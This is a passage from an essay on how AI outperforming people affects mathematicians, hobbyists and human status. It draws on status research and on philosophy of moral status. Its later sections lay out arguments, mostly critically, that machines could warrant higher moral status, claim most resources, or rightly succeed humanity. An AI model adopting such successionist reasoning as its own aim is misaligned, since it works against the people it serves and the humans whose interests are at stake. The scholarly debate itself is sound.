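A person can learn a lot from trying to prove a theorem, even if the attempt fails. A child can learn from a problem that someone has already solved, so problems can still train people after AI has solved them. A doctoral student is in a harder position, because a thesis has to contain something new.

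The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that GPT-5.6 Pro has twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem on which Gowers had spent considerable time, and that he found this strange and "not particularly pleasant". In 2000 he had predicted a golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of mathematics and people would do the rest, though he thought it was unlikely to last long.

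### The hopeful mathematicians

Many of the 20 or so mathematicians whom Understanding AI interviewed in Philadelphia thought the golden age was just starting. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected people to develop theories and frameworks while AI filled in technical details. As AI got stronger, he said, "we'll redefine what are technical details". In a 2014 book, Jordan Ellenberg had described mathematicians as staying just ahead of the computers. Whenever a machine learned to do some piece of research, they reclassified it as computation.

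Social psychologists would recognise this as a group redefining what counts after losing a comparison. But mathematicians did find harder and more interesting work each time, so it is more than a way to save face. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, uses AI to search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review drafts, but he decides what a project is about and which methods to use. Abhishek Saha, a professor in London, wrote on X that AI had done weeks of routine work for him in a day, and that he felt more like a conductor than a whole orchestra.

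Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress and announced there that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, expects that AI will very shortly "become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". When people tell him that AI will never build theories, he answers that they used to say it would never do mathematics at all, and then that it would never do research.

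Chess offers some support for Tsimerman. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people play with a computer's help. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in this format against teams that included grandmasters, and for years writers cited the result as proof that a person and a machine together would beat either alone. As the programs improved, the person's contribution shrank until it made almost no difference. Mathematics is much broader than chess, so the partnership between mathematicians and machines may last longer, but events have moved quickly. Deng gave his optimistic forecast in July and signed the medallists' declaration in September.

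### Who gets the credit?

Mathematicians had argued about credit before the Navier–Stokes announcement. On 2 June 2026, a working group formed after a conference in the Netherlands published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and it has more than 2,600 signatures. The working group holds that credit and responsibility belong to people, not to automated systems. In its view, authors should disclose which tools they used, answer for every error and try to find the earlier work that made a result possible, since AI models often fail to cite it.

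AI-assisted work on the Navier–Stokes equations led to a dispute over copying and credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released AI-assisted results on related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after word of their research got out and of copying their unusual approach. OpenAI denied that it had any access to their work, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Buckmaster also said that OpenAI had pressed him not to credit Alpöge, Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports.

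The Leiden rules could settle who is listed as a paper's author, but they may not keep human work visible. Bachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration* that authors normally cite the results they use, not everything those results depended on. If AI-generated proofs multiply and later proofs build on them, few papers will cite the human work further back in the chain. Mathematicians could then receive less credit even if the rules protect their right to it.

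### A hobby without jobs at stake

Matching decompilation is the hobby of rebuilding a video game's source code from the finished program. The new code has to compile into exactly the same machine instructions as the original, so a computer can check the match. Rebuilding a game this way used to take volunteers years. In 2024 Luke Street, a programmer who makes tools for the hobby, set up decomp.dev, which showed each project's progress as a percentage.

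In October 2026 Street announced that he was closing it. He says AI speeds up the work a great deal when people guide it well, and he blames "bad actors" for the damage, not the technology. GamesRadar's *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* reports that the projects are open to everyone, so people copied unfinished ones and used AI to complete them, sometimes against the wishes of those who had started them. Others raced to release barely working versions for modern computers. The percentages had kept volunteers motivated when every fraction of a percent took real effort, but now they had turned the hobby into "a hollow numbers game".

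His complaint resembles that of the Fields medallists. The volunteers wanted to learn how games they loved worked, and the percentage was a proxy for that learning. According to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, Street could have barred projects that use AI, but their standards vary widely, and he felt one hobbyist should not decide which to allow.

### Why have these fields fared so differently?

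Spectators pay to watch people play chess. Computer chess championships feature far better play than any human event but attract a tiny fraction of the audience, so a stronger program is no substitute for Carlsen. Mathematics differs because society also values it for its results, and a machine's proof is as useful to an engineer or a physicist as a human one. One respondent to the MIT survey imagined an administrator choosing between spending $2,000 on AI use and $40,000 a year on a postdoc.

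This explains quite well who gets paid, but it leaves a lot out. Almost all of Chess.com's members play without an audience and earn nothing. Go has spectators too, and Lee still lost his reason to play. Street's volunteers were unpaid, and AI still disrupted their hobby. Few people outside mathematics ever use most theorems, and universities employ mathematicians partly to teach. And if mathematicians cared mainly about results, far more than six of them would have been very happy to see AI solve their problem.

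Chess players have two other advantages. They can start a new game however many games machines have won, but only one person or machine can be the first to prove a theorem or finish a decompilation. Organisers can also keep machines out of chess, using arbiters and metal detectors in the playing hall and, less reliably, software online. Mathematicians work unsupervised, and those who avoid AI compete for jobs with people who use it. One respondent would gladly follow a field-wide agreement to limit AI, but without one felt forced to use it.

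| | Who pays | Can people do the same task again for credit? | Can organisers exclude machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Sponsors, spectators and pupils | Yes, in every new game | Mostly, but with difficulty online |
| Mathematics | Universities and research funders | Rarely | Hardly at all |
| Decompilation | Nobody | No | The founder of decomp.dev chose not to try |

Go is harder to explain, because it has the same advantages as chess but is doing worse. This is partly because it was losing players long before AlphaGo. Lee's account suggests another reason, which is that some professionals thought of Go as an art in which the best players came close to perfection, and prize money could not make up for learning that they hadn't.

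Time may also matter. Nobody surveyed young chess professionals a few weeks after Deep Blue's victory, and the boom in chess came more than 20 years later. Mathematicians may also feel better once they know what their work will consist of. But even the chess outcome would be bad for most of the people in the MIT survey, because only a small number of players make a living from tournaments, while millions play for pleasure. If mathematics went the same way, the respondent who just wanted to know the answers could be happy but would probably need another job.

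## What does research on status loss among people predict?

A mathematician who had to find other work would lose standing as well as a salary. Social scientists have studied losses of this kind for about a century, in towns whose factories closed, in elections and among colonised peoples. In nearly every case people lost rank to other people, so the findings apply to AI only if losing rank to a machine has much the same effects.

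### How do people get status?

The sociologist Max Weber distinguished inequality of resources, power and status. Cecilia Ridgeway, a sociologist at Stanford University, thinks her colleagues neglect status, although people care about it as much as the other two. In *Why Status Matters for Inequality*, Ridgeway (2014) recalls an airport shoe-shine man who told her "I want her to be someone" about his daughter, whom he was working to help become a physician.

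*Understanding the Nature of Status Inequality* (Ridgeway, 2018) argues that people who work towards a shared goal give esteem and influence to those who seem to contribute most, which in Western societies usually means those who seem competent and try hard. People can't see competence directly, so they rely on status beliefs, which are shared assumptions about which types of people are more able and deserve more respect. These beliefs affect even those who reject them. Ridgeway gives the example of someone who thinks a woman would make a slightly better police chief than her male rival but picks the man because they expect others to accept him more readily.

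Status beliefs form quickly. In Ridgeway's experiments, when one type of person controlled more resources than another, participants, even those in the poorer group, came to think that most people would consider the richer type more competent. The belief then makes the inequality look fair, since the people at the top seem to have earned their place.

People also defer to those they fear. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished dominance, which is deference won by force or threats, from prestige, which is deference freely given. They think prestige evolved because pleasing a skilled hunter or healer let people stay close enough to learn. Ridgeway found that group members turned on someone who tried to take over without the competence to justify it.

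However, prestige follows competence only loosely, and people seem able to respect one person while relying on another. In *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (2019), Charlotte Brand and Alex Mesoudi gave a general-knowledge quiz to 150 people from 30 existing groups in Cornwall, England. Members with more prestige did not score higher. When the groups had to pick someone to answer bonus questions, they tended to choose members who had scored well rather than prestigious ones.

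Herbert Blumer, an American sociologist, studied the status of whole groups. According to Bobo (1999), in *Prejudice as Group Position*, Blumer argued in 1958 that racial prejudice is mainly a sense of where one's own group ought to stand, and that in a dominant group it has four elements:

- a feeling of superiority
- a belief that the other group is fundamentally different
- a claim to certain jobs, property, decisions and positions of prestige
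- a fear that the other group wants a larger share of them

Blumer thought that feeling superior to another group and seeing it as alien could produce dislike, but that prejudice also required a sense of entitlement to certain advantages and a fear that the other group wanted to take them. The idea of status threat, the perception that one's group is losing its rank whether or not its income falls, comes from this account.

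### Did status threat elect Donald Trump?

Many commentators attributed Trump's 2016 victory to the anger of workers who had lost out economically. *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (Mutz, 2018) tested this explanation by surveying the same 1,088 Americans in October 2012 and October 2016. Comparing each person's answers in the two years rules out explanations based on anything about that person that stayed the same.

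People who had come to favour hierarchy over equality between groups were more likely than others to move towards Trump, the Republican candidate, but people whose income had fallen or who had lost a job were not. Psychologists call this preference for hierarchy social dominance orientation, and it tends to rise when people feel threatened. Voters also moved towards Trump if their views on trade, immigration and China had become closer to his or further from the Democratic candidate's.

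Mutz concluded that white Americans feared for their rank at home and for their country's rank abroad. But the survey had no direct question about status threat. The average rise in social dominance orientation added only about one percentage point to the chance of voting Republican, while changes in the candidates' positions on trade added almost five. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether voters who oppose trade are worried about status or about jobs.

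In *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018), Stephen Morgan, a sociologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks many white voters without a degree favoured Trump because they were worried about jobs. He reanalysed a second survey that Mutz had used to explain these voters' support for Trump. He counted opposition to free trade and the view that China threatens American jobs as material interests, where Mutz had counted them as signs of status threat. The table shows how much larger Trump's vote share was among white voters without a bachelor's degree than among those with one.

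| What the analysis holds constant | Gap in Trump's vote share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Background, such as age, sex and income | 24.2 |
| Background and material interests | 7.3 |
| Background, material interests, immigration and foreign policy | 1.0 |
| Background and status threat | 0.6 |

Either set of attitudes can account for nearly the whole gap, so Morgan wrote that "the horse race is probably a tie". Mutz defended her data and methods in *Response to Morgan*. The political scientist Morris Fiorina (2024) says of their exchange that one researcher may treat a variable as cultural when another treats it as economic. More analysis of the same surveys is unlikely to settle what people meant when they objected to trade.

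Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The Politics of Social Status*, treat status as something that both economic and cultural change can lower. They used international surveys that ask people to place themselves on a ten-rung social ladder. In 15 countries in 2009, people who placed themselves lower were more likely to have voted for a right-wing populist party. Among people with the same education, occupation and income, the probability was about 6% for those fairly high on the ladder and about 11% for those fairly low.

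Gidron and Hall also followed 12 countries from about 1990 to 2014. In ten of them, the status of men without a college education fell relative to the national average. On an LSE blog, they called the declines "modest but remarkably consistent". Part of the decline may be due to a change in the group's makeup. As more young men went to college, those without a degree became a smaller and more disadvantaged part of the population, so their average status could fall even if no individual felt less respected. Oesch (2021), who sorted people by occupation instead of education, found conflicting evidence on whether the working class had lost status. Gidron and Hall say their data can't establish cause.

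### What happens to people who lose their work?

Marienthal, a village south of Vienna, lost its only factory in 1930. From November 1931 to May 1932, a team led by Paul Lazarsfeld studied the effects. University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study* reports that about half of the workers were unemployed and that unemployment affected three quarters of the families. The team kept records on 478 families, wrote down the life histories of 62 people and had 80 people fill in time sheets, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020). Marie Jahoda wrote most of the team's book, published in 1933.

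The villagers had unlimited free time but did less than before. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although borrowing had become free. The psychologist Oscar Oeser recounts that 88 of 100 men carried no watch and that people were late even for meals. The researchers classed 23% of families as unbroken, 69% as resigned and 8% as broken, meaning that this last group no longer looked after their children or kept up appearances.

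The study began as an attempt to answer a political question. Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democrats, wanted to know whether long unemployment made workers revolutionary or apathetic. The historian Nathan Marcus reports in *Austria* that resignation and idleness reduced people's interest in politics.

Marienthal's people lost their wages along with their work, and the researchers found that morale was lower in families with less income. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month per adult or equivalent, while apathetic ones had about 19. Poverty therefore explains some of the despair, but it doesn't explain why people stopped borrowing free books when they had more time to read.

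Researchers have begun to look for milder versions of these effects among people who still have jobs but fear that AI will take them. Yang (2026), in *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior*, uses the idea of identity threat, an experience that signals harm to the value, meaning or practice of a person's identity. A lawyer might feel it if clients stopped valuing legal knowledge, if the work came to seem pointless or if there were no cases left to argue. Yang surveyed employees three times and found that those who thought AI was more likely to replace them identified less with their profession, found their work less meaningful and felt less secure, and in turn withdrew more from their work. The links were weaker among people confident that they could master new technology. Some of the influence may run the other way, since people who already dislike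 their job may be readier to believe that a machine could do it.

People who work alongside a very good machine may also lose some of the credit. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people videos of a team meeting that included an AI system. Participants generally felt more ownership of the results, and found the job more meaningful, when the AI was less competent or took less initiative. The sample was small, and nobody's actual work was at stake.

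Fear of losing a job doesn't necessarily lower its status. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Work*, asked 62 students in China to imagine their likely future job under different conditions. A 50% chance of dismissal within a year, meant to represent the threat from AI, made the job feel much more threatened than a 5% chance. The higher chance made no significant difference to the status they gave the job, which depended on their ability and their place in the hierarchy. The students may have assumed that dismissal would be temporary, or that their ability would still matter afterwards.

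### What happens to peoples who lose self-rule?

The Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains, lost much more than jobs. Their chief Plenty Coups told a biographer that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "After this nothing happened." But he lived for about another half-century after the buffalo went away, and he farmed, negotiated in Washington and led his people. The philosopher Jonathan Lear tries to make sense of the remark in *Radical Hope* (2006).

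Lear takes the remark literally. A Crow man won honour by counting coups, for example by touching an armed enemy with a stick and getting away. Preparing a meal or raising a child got much of its meaning from the hunt and from war with the Sioux. After the Crow moved to a reservation in the 1880s, the United States government stopped the fighting. Someone could still touch a Sioux with a stick, but it would no longer count as brave. In Lear's reading, the Crow lost the standards that had made one life better than another, and without those standards nothing could count as happening anymore.

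Plenty Coups found a way to go on in a dream he had as a boy, in which a storm knocked down every tree but the one where a chickadee lived. The elders admired the chickadee because it listens and learns from others. Plenty Coups took the dream as advice to learn from the whites and work with them, without yet knowing what a good Crow life would then be. Lear calls this radical hope. The Crow kept part of their land, and Plenty Coups encouraged the young to go to school. Lear relies on the words of one old man, which reached him through interpreters and a white biographer, and he presents his book as an account of what Plenty Coups might have meant rather than as history.

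In *Cultural continuity as a hedge against suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde compared youth suicide from 1987 to 1992 across 196 First Nations communities in British Columbia. They recorded whether each community had six things: a degree of self-government, active land claims, cultural facilities, and some control over its schools, its health services, and its police and fire services.

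About 137 young people per 100,000 died by suicide each year in communities with none of the six, and nobody did in communities with all six. Self-government made the largest difference, with a rate of 18 in communities with it and 121 in those without it. According to a summary published by Ɂehdzo Got’ı̨nę Gots’ę́ Nákedı, a land and wildlife board in northern Canada, Chandler and Lalonde found the same pattern in data from 1993 to 2000. They then added two markers, local control of child welfare and a band council with a majority of women.

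The zero is less remarkable than it looks, because few communities had all six markers, and even at the highest rate, a community with 100 young people would have about an even chance of no suicides in five years. But the second period makes it somewhat less likely that chance produced the pattern. Communities that are already doing well may also be better at winning self-government, so the figures don't prove that self-government saves lives.

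The communities that did better had more influence over their own affairs. They had not become more capable than the rest of Canada, and other Canadians had not necessarily come to esteem them more. If the link is causal, people may be able to bear being a small and less powerful group as long as they run their own schools and clinics. Losing influence would then be more dangerous for humanity than no longer being the most capable.

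### Is losing rank to machines the same kind of loss?

If machines overtook humans at everything, everyone would drop at once. Status is relative, and Gidron and Hall's measure compares each group with the national average, so it would not change if all people fell equally. Similarly, Magnus Carlsen kept his rank among human chess players when phones became able to beat grandmasters.

The Crow warriors also lost status together, but this did not comfort them. Unlike chess players, they could no longer compete by the standard they had always used. A shared loss of status therefore protects people's rank among themselves only if they can continue the contest that decided it. Many professional contests are closer to the Crow's case. A tax adviser's standing, for example, depends on clients who need tax advice, and they could all leave at once.

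Machines also don't seem to want anyone's respect, so they may not fit the fourth element in Blumer's account, a rival group that wants a larger share. But people can give prestige to someone who never asked for it, and by Ridgeway's rule they give influence to whoever contributes most. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment mostly adopted whichever method their AI agent favoured, even though it didn't demand their deference.

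People can defer to a machine without admiring it, as drivers do when they follow a satnav. The machine then gains no status, but a taxi driver who spent years memorising the streets can still lose status, because passengers no longer need that knowledge. If a company orders its staff to follow an AI system's instructions, their deference is not freely given, and they may react as people do to a domineering boss who hasn't earned their respect. They would probably blame the company, which does have interests of its own.

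Rising living standards would remove one cause of the misery in Marienthal, but they may not prevent status threat. Mutz points out that Trump won during an economic recovery. One threat she studied resembles the loss of human primacy because it concerned the rank of a whole country. The share of Americans who said the United States stands above all other countries fell from 38% in 2011 to 28% in 2014, while unemployment was going down. If Morgan is right, however, many voters who worried about China were thinking of their jobs, and a society that made everyone richer would have less to fear from such voters.

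The comparison is most convincing where people award status for competence. A well-argued report used to show that its author could think, but now it may show only that the author has a good AI model. In Ridgeway's terms, people still award status for competence but need new signs of who contributes. Ridgeway and Markus (2022) note in *The Significance of Status* that beliefs about which people are worthy and competent change over history. Instead of well-argued reports, employers might look for good judgement or reliability, or fall back on cruder signs such as accent, age or the name of a university.

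Control of AI could become one of the new signs of status. Ridgeway's experiments suggest that people mistake the advantages of having resources for personal ability. Someone who can afford a better model will write better letters and make fewer mistakes, and others may conclude that people of that type are cleverer, even though the advantage comes from the model. Differences in access to AI could therefore lead people to believe that some countries or classes are naturally superior.

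Marienthal's unemployed lost interest in politics, while voters who felt their status falling turned to populists. How much people still had to lose may explain the difference. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025) links far-right support to threats to status among people who still have something to lose. Gidron and Hall expected the same, but in their data people with the lowest social status were at least as likely to vote for populists as those just above them. If this explanation is right, anger about AI would peak while most people still had jobs to defend, and resignation would come later. People would then have a limited period in which they were both worried and active enough to demand a say.

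### Who would fall furthest?

Highly educated workers have the most status to lose as AI makes intelligence abundant. Robots still struggle in unfamiliar places, so a plumber's skill may stay scarce for longer than a lawyer's. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues varied how much of a job AI did. A job's standing rose when AI did a little of the work but fell when it did a lot. Complex office jobs such as financial analysis began to lose status at a lower level of AI involvement than routine office jobs, although they still ranked higher.

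These workers may also be badly prepared to lose status because many of them think they earned it. The British sociologist Michael Young popularized the word "meritocracy" in a 1958 satire, *The Rise of the Meritocracy*. In his imagined Britain, intelligence and effort decide everyone's place. The successful believe they deserve all they have, and the rest, who can no longer tell themselves that they never had a chance, eventually revolt.

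Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard University, argues in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) that the United States has come to resemble this. He says graduates look down on people without degrees, who feel humiliated and turn to populists. He adds that successful people owe much to luck, because nobody deserves to live in a society that happens to prize their talents. AI could illustrate this by halving the income of a translator who is as gifted and hard-working as ever, which would suggest that her old income depended on the scarcity of her skill as well as on her merit.

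It could also make failure easier to bear. Young's losers had no excuse, but a lawyer replaced by a machine has a very good one, and people seem to take losing a job to a robot less personally than losing it to a colleague. The excuse would be weaker if other lawyers kept their jobs by using AI better, which is more likely in the next few years.

Wealth and connections depend much less on competence. Shares pay dividends regardless of the owner's ability, and if AI shifts income from wages to capital, owners will gain. Ridgeway notes that status spreads by association, so people try to mix with those who already have it. If any applicant can submit excellent work, employers may rely more on personal recommendations, which favour people who know influential families.

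Older hierarchies have often survived a change in technology. Blumer argued in 1965 that industry usually adapted to racial hierarchies rather than breaking them down, as many economists had expected, because employers hired and promoted in ways that customers and workers would accept. In Japan, the samurai's skill itself became obsolete. In the 1870s the new government replaced them with conscripts carrying rifles, ended their stipends and banned them from wearing swords in public. The conscripts defeated a samurai rebellion in 1877. Yet the economic historian Gregory Clark reports in *The Son Also Rises* (2014) that rare samurai surnames still appeared unusually often among Japan's professors, lawyers and medical researchers more than a century later.

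The samurai kept their rank partly by moving into administration, business and scholarship, where their education was useful. Educated workers could not do the same if machines were better in every field they might move to. So the example is better evidence that family advantage helps preserve status than that skill does. It is also weak evidence about elites whose property a government takes away, such as the Russian nobility after 1917.

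The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because many educated people are also rich. A 60-year-old surgeon with a paid-off house, a pension and a famous name can lose her monopoly on surgical skill and still be respected, while a 23-year-old graduate with student debt has only the degree to rely on. Young people from modest families who were told to study as the way up, like the shoe-shine man's daughter, probably have the most to lose, because a profession such as medicine could lose its prestige just as they enter it.

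## Does human worth depend on being the most capable?

When a profession loses prestige, its members lose esteem, but most people would say they are worth as much as before. Philosophers call this kind of worth moral status, the standing that makes a being's interests count in their own right. A dog has moral status, so someone who kicks it wrongs the dog itself and not just its owner. Whether people would keep their moral status if machines became more capable than they are depends on what that status is based on.

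### What makes people matter?

| Source of moral status | What follows if machines are more capable |
|---|---|
| How well a being reasons | A machine could count for more than a person |
| Reasoning well enough to answer for one's actions | People keep full status, and machines may gain it too |
| The ability to feel pleasure and pain | Nothing, though a machine that felt would also count |
| Relationships with others | Nothing, as long as the relationships last |
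| Being human | Nothing |
| Bearing God's image | Nothing, unless the image consists in reason |

Few philosophers think moral status rises steadily with reasoning ability, because then a broken leg would matter more if the person who broke it reasoned better. Immanuel Kant thought people have dignity because they can act on reasons, and many of his followers treat this ability as a threshold. Anyone who reaches it counts fully, so a genius or a superintelligence would count no more than anyone else who reaches it.

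But newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities don't reach the threshold, which is one reason to look for another basis for human worth. In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. His test includes babies, but also mice. Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has a severe cognitive disability, argues that being someone's child gives a person a moral claim, whatever that person can do.

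Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humans as such. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without people. He thought it reasonable to ask anyone who agreed with the aliens whose side they were on. Peter Singer calls this kind of loyalty speciesism and compares it to racism.

These philosophers disagree about a great deal, but none of them thinks that people matter because they are the cleverest beings. Being surpassed would therefore not lower people's moral status, unless there is a higher threshold that machines could reach and people could not.

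### Is there a status above that of persons?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that human worth depends on being the most capable. He was writing about technologically enhanced humans, but his argument applies to any being. He assumes that everyone who has the traits needed to be a person has equal moral status. Personhood is a threshold on this view, so someone who can already answer for their actions doesn't become more of a person by reasoning better. Persons also seem to be inviolable, meaning that others may not sacrifice them for a greater good, and it is hard to imagine a higher status than that. Nobody has managed to describe what would qualify a being for one.

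Agar (2012) answers all three points in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. He compares personhood to the intermediate class at a school that teaches Spanish. The school treats everyone in the class alike, even those who barely passed the entry test, but it sends much better speakers to the advanced class. Perhaps the differences in reasoning between humans are likewise too small to matter morally, while much larger ones would matter.

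He follows the philosopher Jeff McMahan in thinking that inviolability comes in degrees. It might be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power station to stop the reactor destroying a town, but wrong to sacrifice a being with a higher status even to save that many people.

Agar doesn't expect people to be able to describe the higher status. If the status depends on a kind of thinking that humans can't do, anyone who really understood that thinking could do it, at least haltingly, and would already have the status.

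He also argues that such a status probably exists. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning has no known upper limit, so he thinks there is probably at least one more step above the human range. He adds that people should defer to far more intelligent beings on this question, as weak mathematics students defer to strong ones.

Agar's replies to Buchanan show that a status higher than that of persons is possible, but his case that it exists is weak. Sheep differ from rocks because they can feel, and persons differ from sheep because they can answer for their actions. Each step adds a new kind of ability, which a machine that only reasoned better than people would not have. Deferring to a more capable being is also riskier here than in mathematics, because a being that declares itself worth more stands to gain from the answer. Agar has only sincere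 beings in mind, but many slaveholders sincerely believed they were superior. Humans have the same motive to set the highest threshold for status at a level they can reach.

### Would it be wrong to create such beings?

Agar calls beings with a higher moral status than persons "post-persons" and thinks it would be wrong to risk creating them, even if they behaved perfectly. Researchers perform lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for people, but they are not permitted to do this to one person for the benefit of others. If the reason is that nobody involved has a higher status than a person, people would lose this protection once post-persons existed. Post-persons would then be justified in experimenting on people to cure their own diseases. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar advises against it.

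Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds a flaw in the comparison with monkeys. Humans often mistreat monkeys, but Agar assumes that post-persons would treat people only as morality allows. A fairer comparison would be with monkeys in a world where humans never wronged them, and those monkeys might be no worse off than if humans had never existed.

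Douglas adds that creating post-persons might be worth the harm to people. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add humans to a world of only other animals. The animals will suffer for it, but many of the humans will have rich lives, and it isn't obvious that the observer should refuse. The example shows that harm to existing beings doesn't settle the matter. But readers belong to the species that gained, and the observer loses nothing either way. People deciding whether to build post-persons would be more like monkeys deciding whether to create humans, because they could be the ones harmed.

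### Can equals have stronger claims?

Machines might have a claim to most of the world's resources without having a higher moral status than people. The philosopher David DeGrazia tentatively defends the view that all sentient beings have the same status but some have more or stronger interests, as Douglas (2012) explains in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*. On this view, a firefighter should normally save a person before a dog because the person has more or stronger interests, not a higher status.

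In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) apply this kind of reasoning to machines. They distinguish a "super-patient", which has a higher moral status than a human, from a "super-beneficiary", which gets far more well-being from the same resources. They think super-patients are controversial but expect super-beneficiaries to become possible on most popular theories of well-being. Digital minds could need few resources to run, think thousands of times faster than people and enjoy pleasures that don't fade with repetition. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it could support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life.

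All this assumes that digital minds could have experiences or interests that matter morally, which nobody has established for any existing system. If they could, equal treatment alone would endanger people. Software can copy itself quickly, so a basic income paid equally to everyone would soon run out or shrink below what a human needs to live, and if each copy had an equal vote, the copies would outvote humans.

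*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that Shulman and Bostrom mix up being outweighed by many ordinary digital minds with being outweighed by a single super-beneficiary. A billion ordinary digital minds would outweigh one person only as any crowd does, and none of them would be a super-beneficiary. The distinction matters for dignity because being outnumbered doesn't reflect on anyone's worth. But it would be little comfort to someone who lost their income to the crowd, and it doesn't affect the cases in which a single mind runs faster or feels more.

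Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would give up almost nothing by accepting it. Humans would have as much as they do now once total resources had grown 10,000-fold, and Shulman and Bostrom expect growth well beyond that.

Shulman and Bostrom think some special rules for digital minds would be fair. If people could produce a baby every few minutes, governments would limit births, so they could limit the copying of digital minds too. But Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds with equal status would resemble racial supremacy. In defence of protecting humans, they note that societies already look after minorities with expensive needs, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

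The arrangement would be harder to maintain than to design, because the humans it protected would soon be a tiny minority. One option is to build most digital minds so that they want to uphold it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that there may be something wrong with engineering a mind to consent, as there might be with editing an embryo's genes to produce an obedient child.

### Should people welcome their successors?

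Some people think humanity should hand the future to machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. They would inherit human culture instead of human genes and develop it much further than people could. People would benefit from the machines' work for a while and then, like elderly parents, fade away.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, reaches a similar conclusion. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) summarises his reasoning in four steps. The world has no consensus on how to proceed, researchers will eventually create true intelligence, it will surpass human intelligence, and power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents. In the abstract of a talk, Sutton, in *The future of AI*, calls AI the next big step in the development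 of the universe and says people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

Sutton's four steps are a forecast, and it is uncertain because the most intelligent agents often don't hold power. Even if the forecast is correct, that doesn't make the outcome good or give people a reason to hasten it.

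Comparing the machines that might replace us to our children leaves out what makes succession between generations bearable. Parents die of old age, and their children don't normally take their food or land by force. Human life also goes on in other families, whereas if machines replaced humanity, there would be no more human children.

The successors might also feel nothing. Bostrom warned in 2014 that advanced machines could build a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody to benefit from them, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Anyone who values successors for the lives they would lead needs to know that they would be conscious.

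Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium where supporters of the idea discussed how to create a "Worthy Successor". Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, told the symposium that AI could remain a tool instead. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that because thinking about AI risk is painful, people will be drawn to beliefs that make the replacement of humanity seem desirable, heroic or inevitable. That may well be true of some supporters, but, like Freud's theory of wounded pride, it doesn't show whether the belief is correct.

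A better reply draws on Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. If people could live well on 0.01% of future resources, even someone who cared mostly about the successors would gain almost nothing from human extinction. Sutton's objection to enslaving machines would be serious if machines had moral status, but it is an argument for living alongside them. He recommends "decentralized cooperation", which he thinks could allow both humans and AI to flourish.

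### Can dignity rest on something machines lack?

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks we concede too much by calling AI "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. People don't call a crane superhuman, although it is much stronger than any builder. Vallor argues that using the word encourages people to value human agency less and obscures what they care about in being human.

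She also wrote that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system. As a claim about tasks, that is much less plausible now, but her point about experience doesn't depend on it. Bentham chose suffering as his test long before any machine could compete with people at thinking. That weakens the suspicion a psychologist might have that she changed the comparison, as people tend to do when machines catch up. The weak point is her certainty that AI has no inner life. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, and a machine that turned out to be conscious would share this ground for dignity with people.

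*Dignity as Answerability*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, bases human dignity on the burden of being answerable rather than on a trait that puts humans above machines. It argues that AI now matches or exceeds people on institutions' behavioural measures of intelligence, self-control and respect for norms, but lacks a self whose identity is bound up with the norms it follows. Institutions often prefer AI to do the work but still want a human to take the blame, an arrangement the paper calls "moral buffering".

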